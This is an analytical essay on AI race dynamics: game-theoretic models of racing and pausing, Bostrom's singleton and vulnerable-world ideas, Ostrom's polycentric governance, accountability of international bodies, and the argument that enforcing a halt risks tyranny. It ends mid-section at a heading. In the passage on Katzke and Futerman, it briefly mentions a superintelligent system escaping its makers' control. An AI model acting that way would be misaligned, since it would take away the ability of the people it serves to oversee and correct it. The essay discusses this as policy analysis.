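# Does ending an AI race require concentrated global authority, and how can a coordinating body be held to account?

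## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state moves faster than it thinks safe because it fears others will get ahead. Many people in AI companies and governments say they would slow down if their rivals did. It is less clear what would make the rivals slow down, whether that requires a central global authority, and who could restrain such an authority.

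Suppose two companies are each about to train a new model. Managers at both believe six more months of testing would make the result safer, and each company would accept the delay if the other did too. But a company that waits alone loses six months of customers, revenue and recruits to its rival, which releases a hastily tested model anyway. So both companies start training immediately, though both would have preferred a joint delay.

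Employees of real companies have described their position similarly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 people at frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable systems), says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) note that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition has driven part of the progress, the White House does not want to lose its edge over China, and very large stock-market listings are in prospect. The companies' proposals therefore depend on others acting too. By the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Axios, *AI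 leaders beg*, 2026).

A national law binds only one country's companies, so countries can still race each other. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to follow and so slow them too, contrary to the common assumption that China would carry on at the same speed and overtake. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they were less able to learn from American models and reuse methods that American companies have already proven. On this estimate, limits on computing power would take away part of the United States' lead, but probably not all of it. The numbers are rough, since outsiders have to infer how much of China's progress depends on following. If they are anywhere near right, though, the United States is reluctant to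 slow down first partly because it overestimates how much ground it would lose, and an international enforcer is not the obvious remedy for that.

Even a short lead in the AI race looks valuable because of what the winner might gain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Since September 2026, the US government has used "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI in general. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. A government that expects its rival's lead to become decisive has reason to fear being dominated, which is much worse than losing sales.

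A halt is an agreed stop to AI development above a stated limit until stated conditions are met. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for something close to this in November 2026. According to Axios's summary of their memo, they wanted shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and wanted each company to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

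### Three questions that are easy to run together

Defection means breaking a shared restraint, or staying out of it, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. In a familiar line of thought about defection, each inference needs its own argument: someone will defect, so someone must punish defectors, so there must be a world authority, and that authority will end up deciding what AI is for.

Some rules need little or no punishment for defection. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, give the rule of the road as an example of pure coordination. Drivers care little which side of the road the law requires, and once the side is set, most of them keep to it for their own sake. They add that global institutions are rarely so simple, because the parties disagree about which rule to have. A limit on AI could also differ from the rule of the road if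 a developer stood to gain by breaking it while everyone else complied.

Even if punishment is necessary, the history of diplomacy suggests that a single body need not do the punishing. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe the classical European balance of power, in which states could bind themselves by treaty but had to resort to self-help if a partner broke it, punishing the breach themselves without a common enforcer. This system was arbitrary, since a weak state with a good case might get nothing. There are other options besides self-help and a single world enforcer. For example, one body might establish that a breach took place and leave it to many states to impose the punishment.

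The last question is whether the body that punishes must also choose values or priorities for everyone. An inspectorate could enforce a single rule, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs, without deciding how people share the wealth from AI, which diseases researchers tackle first, or what values an AI system should have. It would still make some choices about values and priorities, because a ceiling ranks safety above speed and an official who can decide what counts as "dangerous" has some say over what gets built. But enforcing a ceiling involves far fewer of these choices than planning a civilisation would.

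An argument for punishment therefore does not establish that a single body should do the punishing. Someone who objects to a body that imposes its values on the world has not yet given a reason to reject punishment by other means.

### Five functions

Imagine that a group of states agrees that nobody will train an AI model with more than a certain number of FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total that a developer uses in training is a common measure of a model's scale. The agreement creates at least five jobs:

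- Someone has to set the limit, which here means choosing the number.
- Someone has to check compliance, perhaps by visiting data centres or tracking chips. Verification is the general name for the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement.
- Someone has to judge breaches. If a company splits one large training run into two that each stay under the limit, a person or panel must decide whether that counts.
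- Someone has to punish a breach, by cutting off the supply of chips, for instance.
- Someone has to be able to change the rule or end it. Better methods may make a smaller model as dangerous as a larger one once was, and the danger that justified the limit may also pass.

A coordinating body is any organisation that carries out one or more of these functions for several states or companies. Authority is concentrated when one body or a few parties hold several of these functions and others can neither block or review their decisions nor leave.

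The five powers need not be held by the same body. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists eight functions that international bodies might perform for AI, and notes that they could be divided among organisations in several ways. Four of the eight involve rulemaking and enforcement: setting safety standards, helping countries to apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. None of the eight covers ruling on a disputed breach or repealing a rule, and the nearest thing to punishment is the power to issue licences, which presumably includes the power to refuse them. Yet a state worried about tyranny would look hardest at the powers to rule on breaches, punish them and repeal rules.

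The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. Enforcing standards or restrictions is only one of these; others include building scientific consensus, conducting joint research and responding to emergencies. The review leaves open whether a new institution should be tightly centralised or should steer a group of existing ones, how its members should vote, and under what rules they may update its mandate.

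The same questions apply to every case below, from the inspection of nuclear plants to the company pledges of 2026. Who sets the limit, who checks compliance, who judges a breach, who punishes it, who can change or end the rule, and who can hold each of them to account?

### What a singleton is

The term "singleton", coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is often used in this debate to mean "world authority". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

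A world government could be a singleton, but Bostrom's term is much broader. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. A singleton could also arise without a ruler. He imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favour others who follow it. If enough people adopt the code and can monitor one another well enough, the holdouts find it in their own interest to join. If the code became universal and prescribed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, it would count as a singleton.

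Bostrom supports the claim that a singleton is needed by suggesting that independent powers may be unable to avoid arms races. The claim does not imply that a ruler is needed, or that a singleton must control every part of life. A singleton could contain many agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might only guarantee security in the background.

The breadth of the term "singleton" can mislead readers in two ways. A treaty body that enforces one ceiling on training runs is not a singleton, because states could still overrule it, cut its funding or withdraw. A singleton must be able to secure its own supremacy, which takes far more power than stopping a dangerous project. The absence of a ruler also does not guarantee freedom, because people living under a self-enforcing code that has turned out badly may have nobody to petition and no procedure for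 amending it.

A race can also produce a singleton that nobody agreed to. In Bostrom's account, an agency that gains a decisive lead through an AI breakthrough could use it to keep others from catching up. Whatever its origin, a singleton lacks some of the protections of a divided world, where people can leave a badly run state, competitors can overtake it, and better-run neighbours can inspire reform. Under a singleton there is no other state to move to, compete with or learn from, so any restraint on whoever holds power has to come from within.

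### What accountability is

A power-holder is accountable when some people can demand an explanation from it, judge its conduct by a known standard and impose a consequence. This definition follows Grant and Keohane, who add that both sides must broadly accept that the standard is legitimate, that the power-holder is entitled to use its power, and that the others are entitled to question it.

This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A state that bombs another to "hold it accountable" is using coercion. Checks and balances are also different, because they require several parties to agree before anything happens. Accountability always operates afterwards, although the prospect of a penalty may deter abuse. In the US constitution, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is an accountability mechanism. If officials of a powerful coordinating body could commit an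 abuse that left no one able to punish them, accountability would offer little protection, and the five functions would have to be divided beforehand.

Grant and Keohane find seven mechanisms of accountability at work in world politics.

| Mechanism | Who can impose a cost on whom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors on subordinates in one organisation | The UN Secretary-General's authority over UN officials |
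| Supervisory | States on an organisation that they oversee, and on its head | Executive boards govern the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund |
| Fiscal | Funders on the body that they fund | States withhold their UN dues |
| Legal | Courts on officials and agencies | The International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers on firms and governments | Lenders refuse to finance developing countries during a world financial crisis |
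| Peer | Organisations on their counterparts | A marine certification body checked Greenpeace's claims about oil on a Shell rig and broadly backed Shell's figures |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public on anyone who depends on a good name | The United States loses "soft power" when it acts alone |

Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rest mainly on delegation, the principle that power-holders answer to those who gave them their power. Market, peer and reputational accountability rest on participation, the principle that power-holders answer to those affected by their decisions. In a national election, these two groups are largely the same, since voters both grant power and live with the decisions that follow. Internationally, the groups differ. Governments created the World Bank, fund it and control its board, so under delegation it should answer to them,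 and above all to the US Treasury, whereas under participation it should answer to the poor people whose lives its loans change.

Neither principle transfers easily to AI. A halt would affect people in every country, whether it protected them or made them wait for the benefits of better AI, while only a few governments would have created the body that ran it. But giving a say to everyone affected is hard to turn into a procedure. Grant and Keohane remark that this principle would entitle anybody who buys petrol to a seat at meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They see no global public that could act as voters do within a country.

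Someone with delegated authority doesn't have to obey the people who delegated it, either. Judges are accountable for faithfully performing their duties, which include resisting the people who appointed them when those people want the law bent. Inspectors who check compliance with an AI agreement and panels that rule on breaches look more like judges than employees.

Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations, which critics often call unaccountable, are in general more accountable than companies, campaign groups or undemocratic states, because member states supervise and fund them. Only peer pressure and reputation consistently hold very powerful states accountable to outsiders, and these did not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003. A halt enforced directly by one or two great powers might therefore be subject to fewer of the seven accountability mechanisms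 than a halt run by an organisation with a budget, a board and a charter.

A body can be thoroughly accountable and still serve the wrong people. Capture is the control of a body by one of the parties it should constrain or serve. Axios reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture" on the grounds that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's proposed rules and start-ups cannot. Similarly, Buchanan and Keohane write that the World Bank's high accountability to its biggest donors may help perpetuate its defects.

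Buchanan and Keohane therefore propose a standard for when a global institution has the right to rule. It needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must not persist in violating basic human rights, must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver significantly better, and must keep to its own procedures and goals. It must also give outsiders the information they need to judge whether it meets these conditions, and to contest whom it answers to and by what standard. This openness will be hard to achieve in AI, where inspectors would handle commercial and military secrets. Buchanan and Keohane treat openness as a very strong presumption that good reasons can sometimes override.

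## Why a race may need an enforcer, and when it does not

The difficulty of holding a global enforcer to account would matter much less if a race could end without anyone punishing defectors. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic reason to doubt that it could in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people with no common power over them live in a state of war, because each has reason to strike before a neighbour does. He thought that promises of peace would not make them secure unless some power could enforce those promises.

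### Competition that destroys what it does not reward

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied a similar idea to all kinds of competition in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, is his name for competition that leaves everybody worse off although nobody wants that result. In one of his fourteen examples, rats live on an island with plenty to eat and have time to make art. Once there are ten thousand rats, the most the island can feed, those that give up art to search for food leave more descendants than the others, and after a few generations no rat makes art. In another example, all countries would be better off without armies, but a country that disarms alone risks invasion.

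In each case, competitors want more of one thing, such as food or power, and some discover they can get it by sacrificing something else they value. They prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is further ahead than before. An AI company, for example, might sacrifice six months of testing.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), lists four ways out that Alexander considers: spare resources, physical limits that make the horrible option inefficient, competition to supply things that people like, and coordination. Alexander expects better technology to remove all of these except coordination. He proposes installing "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reads this as favouring a singleton, though Alexander admits that central control risks producing a Stalin.

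Zvi replies by comparing the fourteen examples with the real world. Kingdoms do not reliably expand until they break. Most communities get most people to contribute. Military budgets mostly stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little. He thinks Alexander's pessimism comes from treating life as perfect competition, the economist's model in which many sellers offer identical goods to fully informed buyers and no seller can give up any efficiency and survive. Real competitors usually have some slack. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* makes a related objection, that much of the pessimism disappears if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%.

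This reply is convincing about ordinary life, but Zvi concedes that it would not hold against an AGI or any other very strong optimiser. It does apply to the companies and governments now racing to build such a system, because they are still human institutions with slack. But the fact that most people contribute is reassuring only if most people are enough. A lake stays fairly clean if a few fish farms out of a hundred skip their filters, whereas one reckless AI developer might do irreversible harm.

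### A vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers technologies for which "most people" is not enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The present order has three features:

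- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that over 99% of the population strongly condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

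Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world stable and finds limited promise in two of them, restricting technology and changing people's motives. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours avoiding particularly dangerous lines of research. If a technology let anyone cause mass destruction, changing motives so that half as many people wanted to do so might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a handful could be enough. He keeps the other two remedies, extremely effective preventive policing to deal with individuals and effective global governance to deal with states.

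An AI race between great powers mainly calls for global governance. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, a technology gives powerful actors a strong incentive to use it destructively, and he names AI as one possible source of such a technology. One of his variations on history is even closer to an AI race. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Suppose they had instead left a 1% chance of ignition, and resolving the doubt would have taken ten more years of study. The Manhattan Project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have gone ahead to make a Nazi monopoly on the bomb less likely.

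Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make such problems trivial to solve, by prohibiting the destructive use and inspecting everyone. Without it, decades of effort during and after the Cold War achieved only limited nuclear disarmament, although both superpowers accepted that the danger was real. He also doubts that states could wait for a clear warning before they set up such governance, because negotiations can take decades and the time between a visible danger and a disaster might be very short.

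Preventive policing would become important for AI if better software allowed small groups to build dangerous systems on ordinary computers. Bostrom imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. An agreement that only has to cover very large data centres does not need such extensive surveillance, which is one reason to prefer an early agreement to a late one.

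Bostrom's argument supports less than a world government. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, says almost nothing about the drawbacks of his remedies, and gives no overall verdict on them. If he is right, the world would need the ability to settle only the few disputes in which failure would be devastating. He notes that a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would meet that need. He therefore specifies what a coordinating body would have to achieve, but leaves open whether its power would be legitimate.

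### A race in numbers

Whether anyone has to punish a developer for racing depends largely on how much it gains by racing while others hold back. The game below illustrates this with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Developers A and B each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
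| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each do better if both restrain themselves than if both race. But A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose someone can now punish a developer that races. A developer that races alone gains 1 more than it would under joint restraint, so in a single round restraint holds if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least 1. Better inspection lowers the penalty needed, from at least 10 if inspectors catch one breach in ten to at least 2 if they catch half.

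A penalty that falls on every racer also removes the fear of being the only one to hold back. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and at most 0 by racing, because the expected penalty of at least 1 cancels the payoff of 1. A no longer has to trust B, but it does have to trust whoever detects and punishes breaches. Hobbes argued for a sovereign on similar grounds. But several states could impose the penalty, for example if chip-making countries refused to supply a defector.

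### When assurance is enough

Suppose instead that racing also endangers a developer that races alone, reducing its payoff to 2 while the other payoffs stay the same. A now does better to restrain itself if B does, because 3 is more than 2, but still does better to race if B races. Each developer wants to restrain itself as long as it expects the other to, so they need some assurance about each other's conduct, but they don't need certainty or an enforcer. If A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should restrain itself if p is at least one half.

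Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a game of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma. They begin from two assumptions that supporters of racing make: that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. From these they derive three dangers to the racer itself:

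- A rival that sees such an advantage coming has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished.
- A system able to defeat the armies of superpowers would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to control it.
- If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup far more likely.

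*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The worse racing is compared with mutual restraint, the more doubt a state can tolerate about its rival, so verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

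Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about verification in practice. A project to build superintelligence would at present need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could add to this evidence. Arms inspections often fail because inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance also see enough to threaten the inspected state's security. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable here, because a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian AI work and states could keep its computers apart from those that run military AI. But they acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

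They conclude from this that a treaty would probably not need enforcement, and that the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough". But the prospect of war reintroduces punishment, because an attack by rival states is a penalty. A state that held back only because it feared an attack would not be in a game of pure assurance.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on what governments believe. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally bad. A government concerned with its own survival would then build. Leaders who are confident they can control the technology are playing the game in which the lone racer gets 4, even if they are wrong. Ordinary penalties may not stop them because, as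 Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, no realistic commitment between states can outweigh a threat to a state's survival.

A more detailed model makes the role of these beliefs explicit. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, have two states choose between racing and pausing. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both, a figure that the team bases on surveys of AI researchers. The crucial quantity is C, the cost of that catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. A state whose rival pauses should also pause if

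C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − p) − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything), and s is the chance that a racer's system is safe, which is 0.85. B measures how much racing speeds a state up relative to a pausing rival, and p is the state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

Whether two equally capable states will pause a winner-takes-all race depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe victory would be (C). When there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, each state will pause if the other does, provided C is above about 1.6. A state will pause even if its rival races only if C is above about 8.9. Between these two values, each state needs assurance that the other will pause. If losing is less disastrous (W = 0.7), the lower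 threshold falls to about 0.8.

The model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds, and each implies a different need for enforcement.

| World | What the two states do | What would bring about a joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The danger alone is enough |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Evidence that the other is pausing |
| Preemption | Both race | Penalties, or a change in what they stand to gain or lose |
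| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | A penalty or an inducement for the laggard |

Subversion arises when one state has a clear lead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. It then pauses once C passes about 1.4, even if its rival races, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, only the weaker state needs restraining.

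Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. This is weak evidence about the thresholds, since a government can fund a safety institute and still think that winning is worth the risk. The model is also simplified to two players who choose once, and the team expects more players to make a pause harder. A state that pauses in the model can still win safely later, so it gives up less than it would under a permanent ban.

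If leaders are in the Trust world, they can start building assurance before the stakes are high. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended cooperating early on concrete, lower-stakes matters to create precedents and infrastructure for later agreements. This would help less with a country that expects to win by cheating.

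### When a breach can win for good

Repeated interaction can restrain such a country even without an outside enforcer, because breaking an agreement today may bring retaliation tomorrow. Suppose the earlier game, in which a lone racer gets 4, repeats indefinitely. The discount factor, d, is the present value of one unit of payoff received a round from now, so with d = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next round is worth 0.9 today.

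In an ordinary repeated game, the injured party retaliates by racing in every later round, which leaves both with 1 each for ever. An AI race may not allow that. Let w be the chance that the defector wins for good before anyone can retaliate, and so takes 4 in every later round. The two choices are then worth:

- Keep the agreement: 3 / (1 − d)
- Break it: 4 + [d / (1 − d)] × [4w + (1 − w)]

Developers keep the agreement if keeping it is worth at least as much to them as breaking it. This condition simplifies to d(1 − w) ≥ 1/3, where d is the weight a developer gives to the future and w is the chance that a defector wins for good. If w is zero, d only has to be at least 1/3, so even quite impatient developers keep the agreement. If d is 0.9, they keep it as long as w is at most about 0.63.

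That limit is generous, because the permanent winner in this example gets only as much per round as a temporary cheat. A decisive strategic advantage would presumably be worth more. If it brought 10 per round, w could be at most about 0.21.

A response to a breach must arrive before the defector wins, whoever delivers it. A tribunal that takes two years to reach a verdict cannot deter a developer that needs one year to win, however severe the sentence. A rival that still has its own data centres and staff in place might respond in time. Dismantling data centres as part of a halt would slow a secret project, but it would also slow the honest parties' retaliation. Inspectors can help by detecting a breach early, for example while a developer is still collecting chips.

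Retaliation in this game also means resuming the race, which exposes everyone to the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. Cutting off a defector's chips or electricity would be safer, if the parties could do it quickly enough. An enforcer is most useful here because it could impose a penalty quickly and on the defector alone. States could gain some of that speed by agreeing beforehand which penalty follows each inspection finding.

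### The least cooperative party

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global goods by how many countries must help provide them. One capable country could deflect an asteroid and protect everyone, but eradicating a disease requires every country to stop its spread, because a single remaining source can reinfect the others. Smallpox survived in the wild until health workers contained the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977. Barrett calls goods like eradication "weakest-link" goods because the outcome depends on the country that does least.

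A weakest-link good doesn't necessarily need an enforcer. If every other country has eliminated smallpox, the last one usually has good reason to eliminate it too, and the obstacle is more often poverty or war than a wish to cheat. Money, vaccine and trained staff then achieve more than threats. An AI halt may also depend on its weakest link, since a catastrophe caused by one developer could harm everyone, but the least cooperative party may gain from staying out of the halt. Offering help will persuade that party to join only if it values the help more than the chance of winning the race.

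This dependence also makes the ordinary decency that Nintil and Zvi describe less reassuring for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that ten parties could build a dangerous system and each has an independent 95% chance of keeping an agreement. The chance that all ten keep it is only about 60%. With two parties, it is about 90%. Limiting the number of parties able to build such a system can therefore help a halt as much as making each party more trustworthy. A country with no prospect of building one can stay outside the agreement without endangering it, as long as nobody moves a project there.

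### Two experiments

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) tested Hobbes's claim in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*. In every round, each student in a group of eight received 25 tokens to put in a safe investment or a shared one. The return on the shared investment fell as the group put more into it, much as each boat catches less when too many boats fish the same waters. The group earned the most if everyone limited their use of the shared investment, but each member could earn more by exceeding the limit.

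Groups that could not communicate obtained on average 21% of the possible gain from the shared investment. Groups that could pay a fee to fine a member, but could not talk, obtained 37%, but only 9% after fees and fines. Other groups could talk once and decide whether to adopt a system of fines. Those that adopted one obtained 93%, or 90% after fees and fines, and their members broke the agreement only 4% of the time. Those that decided against fines obtained 56%.

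Hobbes was partly right that agreements need enforcement. Agreements lasted much better when backed by fines, but fines did little good in groups that had made no agreement, and the groups that used them best had chosen to have them. Those groups may have been more cooperative from the start, which weakens the comparison. Some of the enforcement also came from the laboratory setup, which let students see what others had done and prevented anyone from refusing to pay a fine or leaving with the shared investment.

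The other experiment concerns uncertainty about when a danger begins. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges.

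When the threshold was known, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A student who expected the other nine to contribute their shares could avoid losing €15 by paying €6. Most groups reached the threshold, and knowing only that the loss would be between €10 and €20 made little difference.

In other groups, the students knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, an extra €1 chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the contributor. With the 5-cent payment, the chip returned 20 cents to the contributor, although it was worth €2 to the group. The students again faced a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed. Most groups contributed fewer than 100 chips, which made disaster certain.

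Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system becomes uncontrollable, so developers are in a position closer to that of the students who did not know the threshold. A legal ceiling on training runs would make breaches easier to identify, but it would not by itself change the incentive to exceed it, since a developer could still believe that a run slightly above the ceiling was safe. Research that narrowed down where the danger begins could reduce the need for punishment. Without such research, pledges alone are likely to be fragile, even if all parties agree that a disaster is possible.

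A group of eight or ten may be about the right size for studying an AI race between states, since only a few countries could train the most capable systems. These experiments are hard to apply to states mainly because the students had equal resources, small sums at stake and no way to attack each other. Each student also decided alone, whereas a government answers to ministries, companies and perhaps voters, and the researchers guaranteed the rules and the payments. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people respond to these incentives in the predicted direction, but they don't show what penalty would restrain a great power or whether a government could credibly threaten it.

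### Ostrom's case for many centres of authority

Field studies support Ostrom's laboratory results. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems whose users had managed them for generations without privatising them or handing them to a central authority. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check compliance, and the local official who collected the fines kept half the money.

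She found that durable arrangements tended to share several features. The people bound by the rules could help change them. Monitors were users or answered to the users. Penalties started small and rose for repeated or serious breaches, and disputes could be settled with little expense or effort. In larger systems, several layers of organisation handled different tasks. She called a system with many independent decision-making centres "polycentric".

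In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), Ostrom argued that people should not wait for a single global agreement before acting. Cities, regions and countries can try different rules, learn from one another and build trust, and a mistake by one does not bind the rest. She also acknowledged that polluters may move to places with weaker rules, policies may conflict, and some parties may benefit from others' efforts without contributing.

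In a polycentric order for AI, several governments might inspect data centres, and chip makers and cloud companies might refuse to serve a developer that broke the rules. A state could appeal to one authority against the findings of another. Developers could still move training to a country with no limit, unless these governments and companies together controlled something every developer needed, such as advanced chips.

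The villages and fisheries that Ostrom studied also had time to respond to cheating. A herder who cheats grazes a few extra cows, and his neighbours can still fine him next summer because the cheating has not given him power over them. If a breach of an AI agreement takes years to produce a large advantage, many centres of authority have time to notice it, argue about it and respond. If it can bring permanent victory within weeks, they must either agree on the response in advance or give someone the power to act without waiting for them.

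## The argument that enforcing a halt would lead to tyranny

Several critics of an AI halt think that a power strong enough to enforce one would be more dangerous than the AI. Much of this debate took place in 2023 on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) wrote that the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe.

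Belrose left the details to others. Put together from several writers, the argument has four steps:

1. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient, so more and more people can build dangerous AI.
2. Enforcement must therefore cover every country, and eventually intrude on ordinary life.
3. Governments rarely give up powers of this kind.
4. A worldwide authority has no competitors and leaves its subjects nowhere to flee, so if it became tyrannical it might stay that way for ever.

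### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

The economist Robin Hanson (2026), in *AI pause regs look risky*, estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, though he allows for a range of threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. A regulator trying to control AI of a given power would therefore have to watch more companies and countries every year, and would soon have to watch ordinary computers as well as specialised chips. Hanson also sees no natural line between AI and other software. Since regulatory agencies tend to expand even when technology and public opinion don't change, he sees a real risk that an AI regulator would end up covering most software and hardware.

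Matthew Barnett makes a similar argument about training in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. By one very uncertain estimate, better algorithms in computer vision halve the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends applied to a training run that costs $1 billion today, the same result would cost about $90 million after two years, $2.5 million after five and $6,000 after ten.

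That projection is too pessimistic because it assumes that the halt slows neither trend. A halt that included chip factories and large experiments would slow both, and halving the two rates would double the times. Hanson's figure is also for using AI, whereas a ceiling on training runs depends on the cost of building it. Even so, a university will eventually be able to reach a ceiling that only a few companies can reach today, and later perhaps a hobbyist will too.

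How much this matters depends on how long the halt lasts. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people now alive should want to wait. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and brings medicine that keeps them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40. Once he allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Bostrom leaves out future generations, and people who care about them might reasonably wait much longer. A foreword to the paper warns that an overall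 verdict would need to include other important factors too.

A three-year halt would probably end before anyone could train a dangerous system in a garage. The tyranny argument therefore applies mostly to halts that last decades or that nobody knows how to end.

### From data centres to police

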